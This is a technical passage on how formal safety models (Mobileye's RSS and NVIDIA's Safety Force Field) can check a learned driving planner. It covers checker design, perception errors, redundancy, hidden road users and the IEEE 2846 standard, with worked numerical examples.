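Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the creators of RSS, accused NVIDIA of imitation in an editorial, calling SFF a "close replica" and "an inferior version of RSS dressed in green and black". He matched the terms of the two models one by one, equating RSS's proper response with SFF's safety procedure, for example, and said that SFF repeated all five RSS maxims. He also complained that SFF was impossible to evaluate because NVIDIA's paper gave only one simple example of a safety procedure.

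NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. He said that Shashua was "wrong in this matter" and that both companies used mathematics to keep cars from causing accidents, but with different methods (Baumer, 2019, *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*).

Mobileye published first. VentureBeat's *Nvidia's Safety Force Field is mathematically designed to prevent autonomous vehicle crashes* noted on the day of NVIDIA's announcement that Mobileye had presented RSS in October 2017. The article also quoted an NVIDIA director as saying that the company had been developing SFF "for years". NVIDIA dates its own mathematical paper to 2017, but its earliest patent filing for SFF is from 2 February 2018.

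The two models have much in common. Both assume a minimum and a maximum braking rate, and both handle blind corners by assuming a hidden road user moving at a reasonable speed. They are most alike in places without lanes. RSS assumes that a car there will brake along a roughly circular path, and the default safety procedure in NVIDIA's software holds the steering angle and brakes to a stop, which produces much the same path.

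Shashua's list overstates how similar RSS and SFF are. It equates the RSS safe longitudinal distance with "the SFF in One Dimension", a section heading in NVIDIA's introduction. RSS's proper response sets limits that a car must obey, whereas SFF's safety procedure is a standard for comparing other actions. SFF also leaves response time out of its basic rule and doesn't include RSS's fifth maxim, the duty to evade. RSS has no equivalent of SFF's safety potential and doesn't use the chain rule to separate each driver's contribution.

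These documents cannot show whether NVIDIA's engineers took ideas from RSS or reached them independently. "Close replica" is too strong a description of the Safety Force Field, which gives different verdicts from RSS on cut-ins, lane changes and junctions. Still, NVIDIA's introduction should have acknowledged RSS, because it discusses one of Mobileye's five maxims, in quotation marks, but the only work in its reference list is NVIDIA's own.

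## How a verdict becomes a steering and braking command

A learned planner proposes several seconds of motion, whereas RSS and SFF limit what the vehicle does now. Alpamayo-R1's trajectories, for instance, cover 6.4 seconds. If the vehicle plans ten times a second, it follows each trajectory for only a tenth of a second before replacing it. Engineers who place a checker after such a planner must decide how much of the trajectory to check and what the vehicle should do when the check fails.

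### How much of the trajectory to check

Checking only the first step of the trajectory takes the least computation. The checker compares the acceleration that the trajectory requires now with the range that the rules permit. Later parts of the trajectory may lead to a collision, but the checker runs again before the vehicle reaches them. Checking the first step is enough for the RSS proof, which only requires the vehicle to obey the limits at each moment.

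Intel's open-source RSS library checks only the current state, not the trajectory. According to Intel's *Overview*, it does so because the safe distance already allows for the ego vehicle accelerating as hard as it can during its response time. Intel adds that no valid action by the planner can make a safe state unsafe. This is too strong if "unsafe" means that the gap is below the safe distance, since ordinary driving can shrink the gap that far within a fraction of a second. The safe distance guarantees only that there is still room for the proper response afterwards.

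A checker that tests only the first step of a trajectory intervenes late. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary queue, and the planner proposes to hold that speed. With the base-case parameters, the safe distance is 135.4 m, so the checker does nothing until the queue is that close, and then it requires braking at 4 m/s². A checker that tested all 6.4 seconds of the trajectory could reject it from 327 m away, when braking at 1.4 m/s² would be enough.

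Checking every step of a planned trajectory works well for stationary obstacles, but in moving traffic the checker also has to predict where other road users will be. Assuming the worst would make it reject normal driving. It could instead predict that the car in front will hold its speed, but its verdict would then be wrong whenever that car braked hard enough to cause a collision. For example, two cars travelling at 30 m/s are a safe distance apart under RSS if the gap is 85 m. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle keeps to a constant-speed trajectory, they collide after 4.7 seconds. The gap would have to be at least 136 m for the whole trajectory to pass, which is far too strict because the ego vehicle will have replaced the trajectory long before the collision.

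A better test is whether a safe response remains available after the next step. The checker assumes that the ego vehicle follows the proposal for one cycle and then starts to brake, while the front car brakes as hard as it can from the beginning. If the proposal asks for an acceleration p over a cycle of length T, the gap must be at least

d = v₁T + ½pT² + (v₁ + pT)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

This is the RSS formula with the cycle time in place of the response time and the proposed acceleration in place of the maximum. The table shows the result for two cars at 30 m/s and a cycle time of 0.1 s.

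| Proposed acceleration | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | 60.8 m |
| +1 m/s² | 60.0 m |
| 0 | 59.3 m |
| −4 m/s² | 56.3 m |

Any delay before the brakes act lengthens these gaps. With a gap of 59.5 m, the checker would let the ego vehicle hold its speed but not accelerate. If the next proposal fails, the ego vehicle can still stop in time, so the guarantee holds from one cycle to the next. A sensible design would use this test for the guarantee and check the whole trajectory to warn the planner early.

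A check on acceleration needs an accurate value for it, which a trajectory doesn't supply directly. The points in Alpamayo-R1's trajectories are a tenth of a second apart. A checker can calculate speeds from the positions and accelerations from the speeds, but a single point that is 1 cm out of place can change the calculated acceleration by 2 m/s². Checking the command that the controller produces from the trajectory is safer. Intel and NVIDIA both designed their software to act at that stage.

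### Four ways to intervene

When a proposal fails the check, the checker can clamp it to the permitted limits, choose another trajectory, use the nearest permitted control, or discard the proposal and use a fixed response.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | One proposed acceleration and the permitted range | The closest acceleration within the range |
| Filter | Several trajectories, each with a score from the planner | The trajectory with the highest score that passes, if there is one |
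| Nearest permitted control | One steering angle and acceleration, with constraints on both | The permitted combination that departs least from the proposal |
| Fixed response | The vehicle's current state, but no proposal | The proper response in RSS or the safety procedure in SFF |

The simplest method is to clamp the proposed acceleration to the permitted range. If the range is −8 to −4 m/s², a proposal of +1 m/s² becomes −4 m/s², while −5 m/s² goes through unchanged. But clamping can change one part of a manoeuvre and not the rest. Suppose the planner proposes accelerating past a lorry and pulling in ahead of it. If the checker removes the acceleration because of a car in front, the proposed steering still moves the ego vehicle sideways, now towards the lorry. The sideways limits should prevent a collision, but the ego vehicle may end up straddling two lanes.

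Filtering avoids this problem because the vehicle follows a complete trajectory from the planner. Intel's *FAQ* suggests using RSS inside a planner in this way, to influence how it rates driving strategies. However, every candidate may fail. In the best case for the Alpamayo planners in ReactBench-AD, 62% of plans were unsafe. If five candidates failed independently at that rate, all five would fail 9% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a network that fails to react to a pedestrian in one candidate is likely to do the same in the others.

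NVIDIA designed SFF to find the permitted control nearest to the planner's proposal, and the result depends on how the checker weighs steering against braking. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when a car cuts in from the right, and the planner proposes to drive straight on and accelerate at 1 m/s². In this example, the permitted controls are braking at 4 m/s² without steering, holding speed with the front wheels turned 2° to the left, and any combination on the straight line between these two. If one degree of steering counts as much as 1 m/s², the nearest permitted control is to steer 2° left without braking. If one degree counts four times as much, it is to steer 0.5° left and brake at 3 m/s². If another car rules out any steering to the left, the ego vehicle has to brake at 4 m/s².

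Ng does not specify these weights, but they probably need to change with speed. Turning the front wheels by 2° at 30 m/s would require about 11 m/s² of sideways acceleration in a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase, more than ordinary tyres can provide. Ng also says SFF can steer onto a drivable hard shoulder when sharp braking isn't an option.

A fixed response needs no proposal, so it still works if the network crashes or takes too long. This matters for a planner like Alpamayo-R1, which uses 99 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond cycle. A fixed response is also the easiest to verify, because engineers know in advance what the vehicle will do. But it discards the planner's proposal, so the vehicle may brake hard when a small change to that proposal would have been enough.

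### One cycle in pseudocode

A checker can combine these methods. The pseudocode below covers only the case of following another car. It first looks for a candidate that passes, then clamps the best one, and brakes at a fixed rate if the planner produces nothing in time.

```
every 0.1 s:
    limit = +2 m/s²

    for each road user ahead in the lane:
        if gap >= safe distance:
            timer = 0
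        else:
            if timer >= response time:
                limit = -4 m/s²
            timer = timer + 0.1 s

    candidates = trajectories that arrived in time, best first

    if there are no candidates:
        brake at 4 m/s² in the present lane
    else if a candidate's acceleration is between -8 m/s² and limit:
        follow the first such candidate
    else:
        clamp the best candidate's acceleration to that range
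```

The checker must keep a separate timer for each road user from one cycle to the next. Intel's FAQ warns programmers not to delete the library's objects between cycles, because those objects store earlier states. If a measurement error makes the gap look safe for a single cycle, the timer resets and the braking starts later than it should.

A full RSS checker would add sideways limits and a record of which gap became unsafe last. An SFF checker would replace the loop over road users with a test for overlapping claimed sets, and the clamp with a search for the nearest permitted control.

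### A planner that accelerates too long

In the earlier example of two cars 85 m apart, the front car braked at 8 m/s² and the situation became dangerous after 0.2 s. Suppose the ego vehicle is the rear car and has held its speed of 30 m/s. Its response time ends at 0.7 s, when the gap is 83.1 m and the safe distance has grown to 98.1 m. The planner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², but the permitted range is now −8 to −4 m/s², so the checker returns −4 m/s².

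The next table shows what would happen if the checker let the ego vehicle follow the proposal for a few cycles before making it brake at 4 m/s².

| Time spent accelerating at 1 m/s² | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops 7.9 m behind the front car |
| 0.1 s | Stops 4.1 m behind |
| 0.2 s | Stops 0.35 m behind |
| 0.3 s | Hits the front car at 5.2 m/s (19 km/h) |

SFF's basic rule would still allow the proposal at 0.7 s, because the claimed sets would not touch until 0.96 s if the ego vehicle held its speed. An SFF checker would have to account for a delay of about 0.3 s to reject the proposal at the same moment as RSS.

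These figures assume the checker detects the dangerous situation immediately. A checker that runs every 0.1 s may detect it up to 0.1 s late. If engineers add this delay to the response time ρ, it rises from 0.5 s to 0.6 s, and the safe distance for two cars at 30 m/s rises from 79.1 m to 83.8 m. Of the extra 4.7 m, 3 m is the distance the ego vehicle covers in 0.1 s at its present speed, and the rest allows for it accelerating during the longer response time.

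If the engineers ignore the cycle time, a car that accelerates and brakes at the limits could hit the one in front at 6.1 m/s (22 km/h). If they instead count the cycle as part of the original 0.5 s, the safe distance stays the same, but the computer and the brakes have only 0.4 s left to respond.

### From a limit to the brakes

The controller still has to convert a limit of −4 m/s² into a force at the wheels. An 1,800 kg car needs 7,200 N of braking force to slow at that rate. With another 400 kg of passengers and luggage, the same force slows the car at only 3.3 m/s². The stopping distance from 30 m/s then rises from 112.5 m to 137.5 m, enough to cause a collision in the example above. The controller therefore has to measure the actual deceleration and adjust the brakes.

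The steering needs a conversion too, because a car following a bend has no sideways acceleration in RSS's lane coordinates. But at 30 m/s on a bend with a radius of 500 m, its tyres must accelerate it sideways at 1.8 m/s². If a programmer applied a sideways acceleration limit of zero directly to the tyres, the car would go straight on and be 0.9 m off its line after one second. Intel leaves this conversion to the software that enforces the limits.

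CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, includes a simple version of the whole process. CARLA's *RSS* describes its two components. RssSensor sends information about the surroundings to Intel's library and gets back acceleration limits. RssRestrictor then adjusts the throttle, brake and steering values to come as close to those limits as it can. It calculates braking from the vehicle's mass and brake torque, and stops sideways movement by steering back towards the direction of the lane.

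The simulated car may fail to stay within the limits because CARLA's controls are simple and the car takes time to respond. The notes in CARLA's code describe the counter-steering as "only a very rough solution". For real vehicles, CARLA suggests adapting the planned trajectory to the limits and using a control loop that runs more than a thousand times a second. An experiment that uses RssRestrictor therefore tests this rough conversion as well as RSS, and a crash could come from either.

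### Intel's RSS library

Intel wrote its C++ library for researchers. The library takes a list of the road users around the ego vehicle, which other software must produce from sensor data. That software must also classify each pair of vehicles, for example as driving on the same road or meeting at a junction where one has priority.

Intel's *Design for Security* describes the library's output as three ranges of acceleration, one along the lane and one to each side. Intel expects the vehicle's control software to enforce these ranges, since the library doesn't.

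The library can therefore serve as an independent checker without passing its limits to the planner. But the planner may then keep proposing to accelerate while the checker keeps braking. Intel's FAQ recommends feeding the results back to the planner, including planners based on machine learning. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, uses RSS inside its planning module as extra information, whereas CARLA enforces the limits after the vehicle's controller has chosen its commands.

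Intel's program omits the duty to evade. It has no data on which areas are drivable, so it can't check whether swerving would take the car off the road or into an obstacle. The planner may still evade within the limits.

This omission matters most at junctions. Suppose the ego vehicle has priority and another driver could have stopped but doesn't. The full RSS model requires the ego vehicle to evade if it can, but Intel's library lets it continue as before. If the learned planner also fails to react to the other car, the checker gives no protection. Anyone who uses the library as a checker inherits this gap, even though the published model doesn't have it.

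Intel archived the library's code in August 2025 and no longer maintains it. According to the notice in Intel's *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, the company will not fix any more bugs and invites users to make their own copies. Researchers can still use the code, but a manufacturer would have to maintain its own copy.

### The DriveWorks SFF module

Release 3.5.78 of DriveWorks, NVIDIA's software library for automated vehicles, includes an SFF module. NVIDIA labels the release for test and development only. According to NVIDIA, the module takes in the nearby obstacles, the ego vehicle's measured motion, its speed and front-wheel angle, and a map of the lanes. It returns constraints on steering and acceleration, which the calling program then uses to control the vehicle.

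NVIDIA's demonstration program takes a desired steering angle and acceleration, tests them against the constraints and replaces them if they are unsafe. In one of its two built-in scenarios, two cars cut in ahead of the ego vehicle, and in the other the ego vehicle follows a slow car. The program displays a version of the control constraint image, with permitted controls in green and forbidden ones in red. A black circle marks the control before correction and a blue circle marks it afterward, so a user can see how far the checker has moved the command. A dark green circle marks the start of the safety procedure.

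Intel's library returns separate limits for each direction, so it can't represent a trade-off such as braking less if the car also steers away, whereas SFF's constraints can. Both checkers work on the present command, so a learned planner that outputs a trajectory needs a controller to convert it into commands first. Ng says SFF can supervise a human driver as well as an automated system.

### What NVIDIA and Mobileye now describe

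NVIDIA now sells driving software called DRIVE AV. At the start of 2026, the company announced the software's debut in the Mercedes-Benz CLA and expected the car's city-driving assistance to reach US roads by the end of the year. An end-to-end neural network does most of the driving, and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. The system is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it at all times.

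Ali Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, says in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the two stacks provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. He says that using the Alpamayo models with the classical stack helps keep vehicles "within safe boundaries". NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes pairing Alpamayo with "independent safety checks".

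These descriptions don't explain what happens when the stacks disagree. The most specific account is second-hand, from RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), which reports a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president. According to the article, the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which Tariq says is usually the neural network's. This resembles filtering, with candidates from two different planners. But a choice that also depends on comfort is not a veto, and the article doesn't establish whether the classical stack can overrule the network whenever a safety rule fails.

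RoboHorizon also reports that the whole system runs on a single chip. A fault in that chip could affect both stacks, although in the CLA the driver is there to take over. Such a fault would matter more in the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class. According to eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class*, that car has the same pairing of stacks in a Level 4 version, meant for future robotaxis with no driver to supervise them.

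NVIDIA's announcement for the CLA, Kani's article, NVIDIA's product page for DRIVE AV and its March 2025 safety report don't mention the Safety Force Field (SFF). The safety report introduces Halos, NVIDIA's name for its whole range of safety hardware, software and services, and says that Halos includes "an advanced algorithmic safety layer". It describes DriveWorks as software for sensors, data recording, vehicle communication and neural networks, without mentioning an SFF module. NVIDIA may still use SFF under another name or may have replaced it, but these documents aren't evidence for either.

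NVIDIA also uses formal rules offline. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes software that analyses recorded and simulated drives. Some of its tests use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates whether a vehicle can avoid another road user whatever that road user does. These tests identify which obstacles matter for safety in a given situation. They can find faults before NVIDIA releases a planner, but they don't correct its commands during a drive.

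Unlike NVIDIA, Mobileye still refers to its safety model by name. In a July 2025 blog post, Mobileye describes its design as "compound AI", with separate models for sensing, planning and acting, and says RSS encodes safety principles that "don't need to be learned". End-to-end learning has a much smaller role than at NVIDIA. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz mention an extra network output that produces driving commands directly, but treat it as a backup component that fails relatively often.

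Mobileye argues that a network trained to imitate people will prefer common mistakes to rare correct behaviour. Its examples include drivers who roll through stop signs, cut into queues or drive recklessly. It presents RSS as the part of the system that "separates correct from incorrect". That description fits reckless driving better than rolling through stop signs, because a car can roll through a stop sign without breaking any RSS distance rule if nobody else is near the junction. Mobileye needs other rules to prevent that.

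The same slides describe a method for combining three systems when they can't simply vote. A primary system produces an answer, a guardian judges whether it is valid, and a fallback system supplies another if the guardian rejects it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz apply this method to lane detection, but a learned planner, a checker and a fixed response have the same structure.

The combination gives a wrong answer only if at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong answer is 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε = 1/1,000, that is about three in a million. But the failures are not independent if the planner, the checker and the fixed response all rely on the same camera, because all three can fail when it misses a pedestrian.

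## What the checker must know about the road

A checker's proof applies to the cars and people in its calculation, which may differ from those on the road. If the checker's software measures a gap wrongly, the formulas give a wrong result without warning.

### The inputs

| Input | RSS | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Position, size, heading and speed of each road user | Needed | Needed |
| Type of road user | Sets the parameters and possible routes | Sets the safety procedure |
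| Lane geometry | Needed, except in places without lanes | Needed only if the safety procedure follows the lane |
| Priority, including traffic lights | Needed | Left to a separate layer |
| Areas the sensors can't see | Needed | Needed |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also include cones, temporary signs, police directing traffic, and obstacles such as an animal or a mattress that has fallen off a lorry.

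An end-to-end planner may supply none of this, because it can output a trajectory without listing the vehicles around it. Even if it builds an internal list, a checker that relies on that list will miss any cyclist the planner missed.

The checker needs its own perception system, which will probably contain neural networks too. Hasuo calls learned components a big source of perception errors in automated vehicles. The checker therefore applies fixed, proven rules to numbers that have not been proven correct.

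### How errors change the verdict

The Mobileye paper distinguishes four kinds of error: missed objects, phantom objects, wrong measurements, and wrong meanings, such as a red traffic light read as green. The table shows examples for an RSS checker, using the base-case parameters and an ego vehicle speed of 30 m/s.

| Error | Safe distance computed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead missed | None | Any proposal passes, however close the car is |
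| Phantom stationary car 100 m ahead | 135.4 m | Ego vehicle brakes for nothing |
| Front car's speed measured as 32 m/s instead of 30 m/s | 71.4 m instead of 79.1 m | Ego vehicle may follow 7.8 m too close |
| Front car's speed measured as 28 m/s instead of 30 m/s | 86.4 m instead of 79.1 m | Ego vehicle stays 7.3 m further back than necessary |

Suppose the third error leaves the ego vehicle 71.4 m behind the front car. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle does the least that the limits allow, they collide at 7.9 m/s (28 km/h). An error in the ego vehicle's own speed has a larger effect, since underestimating it by only 1 m/s shortens the computed distance by 8.1 m, but a car can usually measure its own speed much better than another car's.

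Distance is harder to measure the further away an object is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an accuracy of 10 cm at 150 m unrealistic for reasonably priced sensors, but 10% feasible. At 79.1 m, an error of 10% is about 8 m, roughly as bad as the speed error above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such errors rarely threaten safety, because a vehicle that drives comfortably stays well clear of the limit. This argument is weak when applied to a checker on a learned planner, because the checker is there in case the planner doesn't keep its distance. The vehicle is then close to the limit, where measurement errors matter most.

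A small measurement error can also make a car appear to be in the wrong lane. In the paper's example, a vehicle has stopped 150 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s. If the stopped vehicle is in the ego vehicle's lane, the ego vehicle must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If it is at the roadside, the ego vehicle does not need to brake hard. The two positions are 5 m apart, so an error of less than 3.5% of the distance is enough to confuse them. Mobileye therefore measures sideways position relative to the lane, using cameras that detect lane markings and vehicles in the same image.

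Phantoms are mostly a nuisance unless another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a driver is 20 m behind the ego vehicle, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and a phantom makes the ego vehicle brake at 4 m/s². If the ego vehicle keeps braking and the driver reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the cars collide 5.5 seconds after the ego vehicle starts to brake. A phantom that disappears within a second would do no harm in this case.

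### Calculating with uncertain measurements

Nistér and colleagues handle ordinary measurement error in SFF by calculating with values at the edge of the confidence interval, the range that should contain the true value. They enlarge each road user's outline, use the shortest distance in the range and assume the highest speed towards the ego vehicle.

For two cars at 30 m/s, the claimed sets normally touch at a gap of 56.25 m. If the front car's speed is uncertain by 1 m/s and the gap by 2 m, the checker assumes that the front car is travelling at 29 m/s and is 2 m closer than measured, so the ego vehicle must act at a measured gap of 61.9 m.

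A lower speed is sometimes the worse case. In the earlier crossing example, a car travelling at 10 m/s needed another 5 m to clear the ego vehicle's path, and could do so even while braking at 8 m/s². With the same braking from 8 m/s, it would stop after 4 m, still in the path. The checker therefore has to test both ends of the speed range.

Some uncertainty is about what an object is. Perceptual Uncertainty Aware RSS, or PURSS, extends RSS to cover this. The method appears in *PURSS* (2020), and one of its developers explains it in a set of slides (Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*). It works in three steps:

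1. The perception system outputs every state of the world that is credible at a chosen confidence level, instead of one best guess. A speed becomes a range, and an object that could be a car or a fixed obstacle becomes an "obstruction".
2. The checker works out which actions are safe in each of these states.
3. It permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

Suppose something is 100 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s. The gap is safe if the object is a car moving at the same speed, but if it is a stationary obstacle, the safe distance is 135.4 m and the ego vehicle must brake. A PURSS checker that cannot rule out a stationary obstacle makes the vehicle brake.

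Engineers can also use PURSS to decide which perception errors matter. As *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains, an error is a potential risk if it makes the checker permit an action that it would forbid given the correct state. Measuring a pedestrian's speed as zero instead of 0.1 m/s is harmless if the permitted actions stay the same.

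In Czarnecki's example requirements, the system must tell whether anything is blocking the lane, and measure its distance to within 5 cm, with an error probability of 10⁻⁹. The requirement for telling a moving car from a fixed obstacle is looser, with an error probability of 10⁻⁴ for only 90% of the time. The 5 cm requirement is stricter than the 10 cm that Mobileye considered unrealistic at 150 m. Czarnecki concluded in 2019 that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level required for collision avoidance.

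*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates a similar idea for controllers in general. Its example is a heater that must keep a pool between 30°C and 40°C using a sensor that can be wrong by 3°C. If the sensor reads 29°C, the water could be anywhere from 26°C to 32°C. The original controller might add 11°C, which could overheat the pool to 43°C, but adding between 4°C and 8°C is safe in every case. If the sensor could be wrong by more than 5°C, no amount of heating would be safe in every case, and the engineers would need a better sensor or a looser requirement. A car following another can still satisfy RSS in every credible state by braking at between 4 and 8 m/s², though greater uncertainty makes it brake more often.

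*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) lets engineers choose the probability that the true RSS distance exceeds the one the vehicle uses. If errors in the front car's estimated speed follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, limiting this probability to 1% adds 4.3 m to the safe distance in the base case, and limiting it to 10⁻⁹ adds 10.7 m.

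That depends on knowing how likely very large errors are, so it is harder than it looks. A network that mistakes a white lorry for sky has misidentified an object rather than mismeasured it, and it may report high confidence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) states more generally that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no firm guarantee. In practice, according to *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), the estimated uncertainty is often so high that the system would intervene too frequently. Both papers favour giving responsibility for safety to a separate channel.

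### Voting among perception systems

Mobileye and NVIDIA both propose separate perception channels for errors that confidence intervals don't cover. NVIDIA's version computes the SFF constraints separately for three or more perception systems and permits a control if the constraints from a majority of the systems permit it. The vote is on steering and braking, so the systems don't have to agree on a list of objects. At least one control always passes because SFF never forbids the safety procedure.

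In Mobileye's version, three subsystems each assess whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority result is used. If one subsystem misses a pedestrian or reports one that isn't there, the other two can outvote it. But they also outvote it when it is the only one to detect a real pedestrian.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate how much voting helps. Let p be the highest probability per hour that any one subsystem makes a dangerous miss, and assume the same limit for phantoms. The probability of two subsystems failing together is at most cp², where c measures how correlated their failures are. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most 6cp².

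If the failures are independent, c is 1, and the system can meet the paper's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour with each subsystem making one dangerous miss and one dangerous phantom in about 77,000 hours. Engineers could check this with roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. If c is 100, each subsystem has to be ten times more reliable.

The weak point is c, which is hard to measure. To meet the target, any two subsystems can make the same kind of error together at most once in about six billion hours. If engineers see no joint failure in 100,000 hours, they can be 95% confident only that joint failures happen less than once in about 33,000 hours. That bound barely constrains c, because it would hold even if the subsystems always failed together. Measuring independence directly still takes the billion hours of testing that voting was meant to avoid.

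The paper instead relies on how the sensors work. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but it makes the camera miss objects and the lidar report phantom ones caused by particles in the air. These differences are a sensible reason to expect c to be small, but they aren't a measurement of it. The paper also says that in heavy fog the affected systems will make the vehicle drive slowly, so a false alarm would do little harm. It doesn't explain how a lidar alone could do this when the other two subsystems can outvote it.

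Nistér and colleagues don't offer even this much. They recommend redundant perception systems without giving any evidence or argument that the systems fail independently.

### Hidden road users

Different sensors don't help when a parked van hides a child from all of them. The checker has to make an assumption about what is behind the van.

RSS requires the ego vehicle to expect a road user in any hidden place, but only at a reasonable speed. Without a bound on that speed, the ego vehicle could never pull out of a side road where a building hides part of the main road, because a fast enough car could always be behind the building. With the base-case parameters, a car on the main road needs 35 m to stop from 50 km/h and 62 m from 70 km/h. If 50 km/h is the assumed limit, the ego vehicle must edge forward until it can see at least 35 m of clear road.

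The vehicle ahead can also hide an obstacle. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car at the base-case distance of 79.1 m when that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary one. RSS doesn't require the ego vehicle to have allowed for this, because the ego vehicle may assume that the driver ahead would have braked properly for any obstacle. The stationary car is now about 84 m away. Braking at 4 m/s² after half a second, the ego vehicle would hit it at 18.6 m/s (67 km/h). Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the ego vehicle in 71 m, so RSS needs its duty to evade to prevent this collision.

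Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim to prove that if everyone follows the rules, nobody collides, even with hidden road users. But the proof assumes that when two road users can't see each other, a third road user is between them. It doesn't cover views blocked by a building, even though that is the paper's first example of an obstructed view.

SFF assumes that there are hidden road users at blind corners and behind parked cars, wherever the implementer could reasonably expect them. The ego vehicle then has to slow down or keep further away. Neither company's paper gives figures for the speeds to assume for hidden road users, and those speeds largely determine how cautious the vehicle is.

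The difference matters most for a child behind a parked car. RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly step into its path. If a child does so 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it hits the child at 8 m/s (29 km/h). At 30 km/h it would have stopped in time. An SFF checker could require the lower speed, but only if its designers had made it assume that an unseen pedestrian there might step out.

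### Pedestrians

Pedestrians in plain view are difficult too, since they have no lane and can change direction quickly. On a residential street, RSS assumes that a standing pedestrian might set off in any direction. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the pedestrian covers 50 cm before stopping, so the ego vehicle must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around them.

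For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 m with the same parameters. This seems to be a mistake, because the RSS formula gives about 5 m.

RSS also requires information about who has priority. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, cars have it on a fast road with a pavement, and at some crossings it changes with the lights. If the checker misclassifies a residential street as a main road, it will let the ego vehicle pass people too fast.

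These rules rely on pedestrians responding to traffic, which someone looking at a phone may not do. SFF can instead allow for a person running in any direction without stopping. Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing 20 m ahead, 3 m to the side of its path. Running at 3 m/s, the pedestrian could reach the path in one second. The vehicle would get there in two seconds if it braked at 4 m/s², so the claimed sets overlap and the vehicle must brake. Under RSS, the 50 cm circle doesn't reach the path, so the vehicle can drive on.

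Applying the SFF assumption to everyone on a pavement would make city driving very slow. NVIDIA has a separate check, Last Safe Arrival, which doesn't assume that pedestrians notice the vehicle before it is in their path. Nistér and colleagues suggest using it in zones that need extra caution.

### When planner and checker fail together

A checker helps only if it works when the planner fails. Suppose a planner ignores one pedestrian in a thousand, and the checker's perception also misses one in a thousand. If these failures are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters. If the planner also ignores half of the pedestrians that the checker misses, the failures coincide once in 2,000 encounters, and the checker only halves the risk.

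A shared camera is the most obvious reason for the planner and checker to fail together, since dirt on the lens or low sun affects both. With separate cameras, dirt on one lens no longer affects both, but low sun still can. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that rain and fog can increase a network's errors in estimating the distance to vehicles ahead. Bad weather can therefore make the planner and checker fail at the same time even if they share nothing else.

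Shared training data can also link the errors of two perception networks, though less visibly. Czarnecki lists gaps in the situations that the data cover, and differences between those situations and real driving, among the causes of perception error. If a manufacturer trains a camera network and a lidar network on recordings from the same test drives, neither will have learned from a situation that never occurred on those drives, even though their sensors differ.

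A camera-based planner such as Alpamayo-R1 is probably best paired with a checker that uses radar and lidar, especially if part of the checker's perception doesn't rely on learning. NVIDIA's separate perception stack and Mobileye's separate sensors are steps in this direction. But Mobileye's argument for independence covers only its perception subsystems, and a planner trained end to end may share failures with any of them.

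Joint failures of planner and checker should be easier to measure than joint failures of two very reliable sensors, because planners still fail often in tests. When a planner fails to respond to a pedestrian, as in ReactBench-AD, engineers could check whether the checker's perception misses the same person, and count how often this happens. ReactBench-AD alters only camera images, so testing a checker that uses radar or lidar would require matching changes to that data.

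## What IEEE 2846 requires a safety model to assume

Even a checker with perfect sensors can't measure how hard the car ahead will brake in the next few seconds. It has to assume a limit, and both RSS and SFF leave the developer to choose it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022, on 22 April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). For each of a set of common traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they design a safety model for an automated vehicle. The standard doesn't require any particular model.

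### What the standard covers

The requirement applies to "safety-related models", which IEEE (2022), an overview of the standard, defines as representations of driving behaviour based on assumptions about what other road users will do. Under this definition, a model can be a set of equations, conceptual rules or a driving policy, and examples include motion planners and onboard safety checkers. RSS and SFF both fit the definition.

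A learned planner may have no parameter for how hard the car in front can brake. It can still be used with a checker that supplies this assumption, because the overview allows a combination of models to cover the assumptions between them. In one of the overview's examples of verification, a monitoring system evaluates the planner's output and confirms that the planned trajectories take the assumptions into account.

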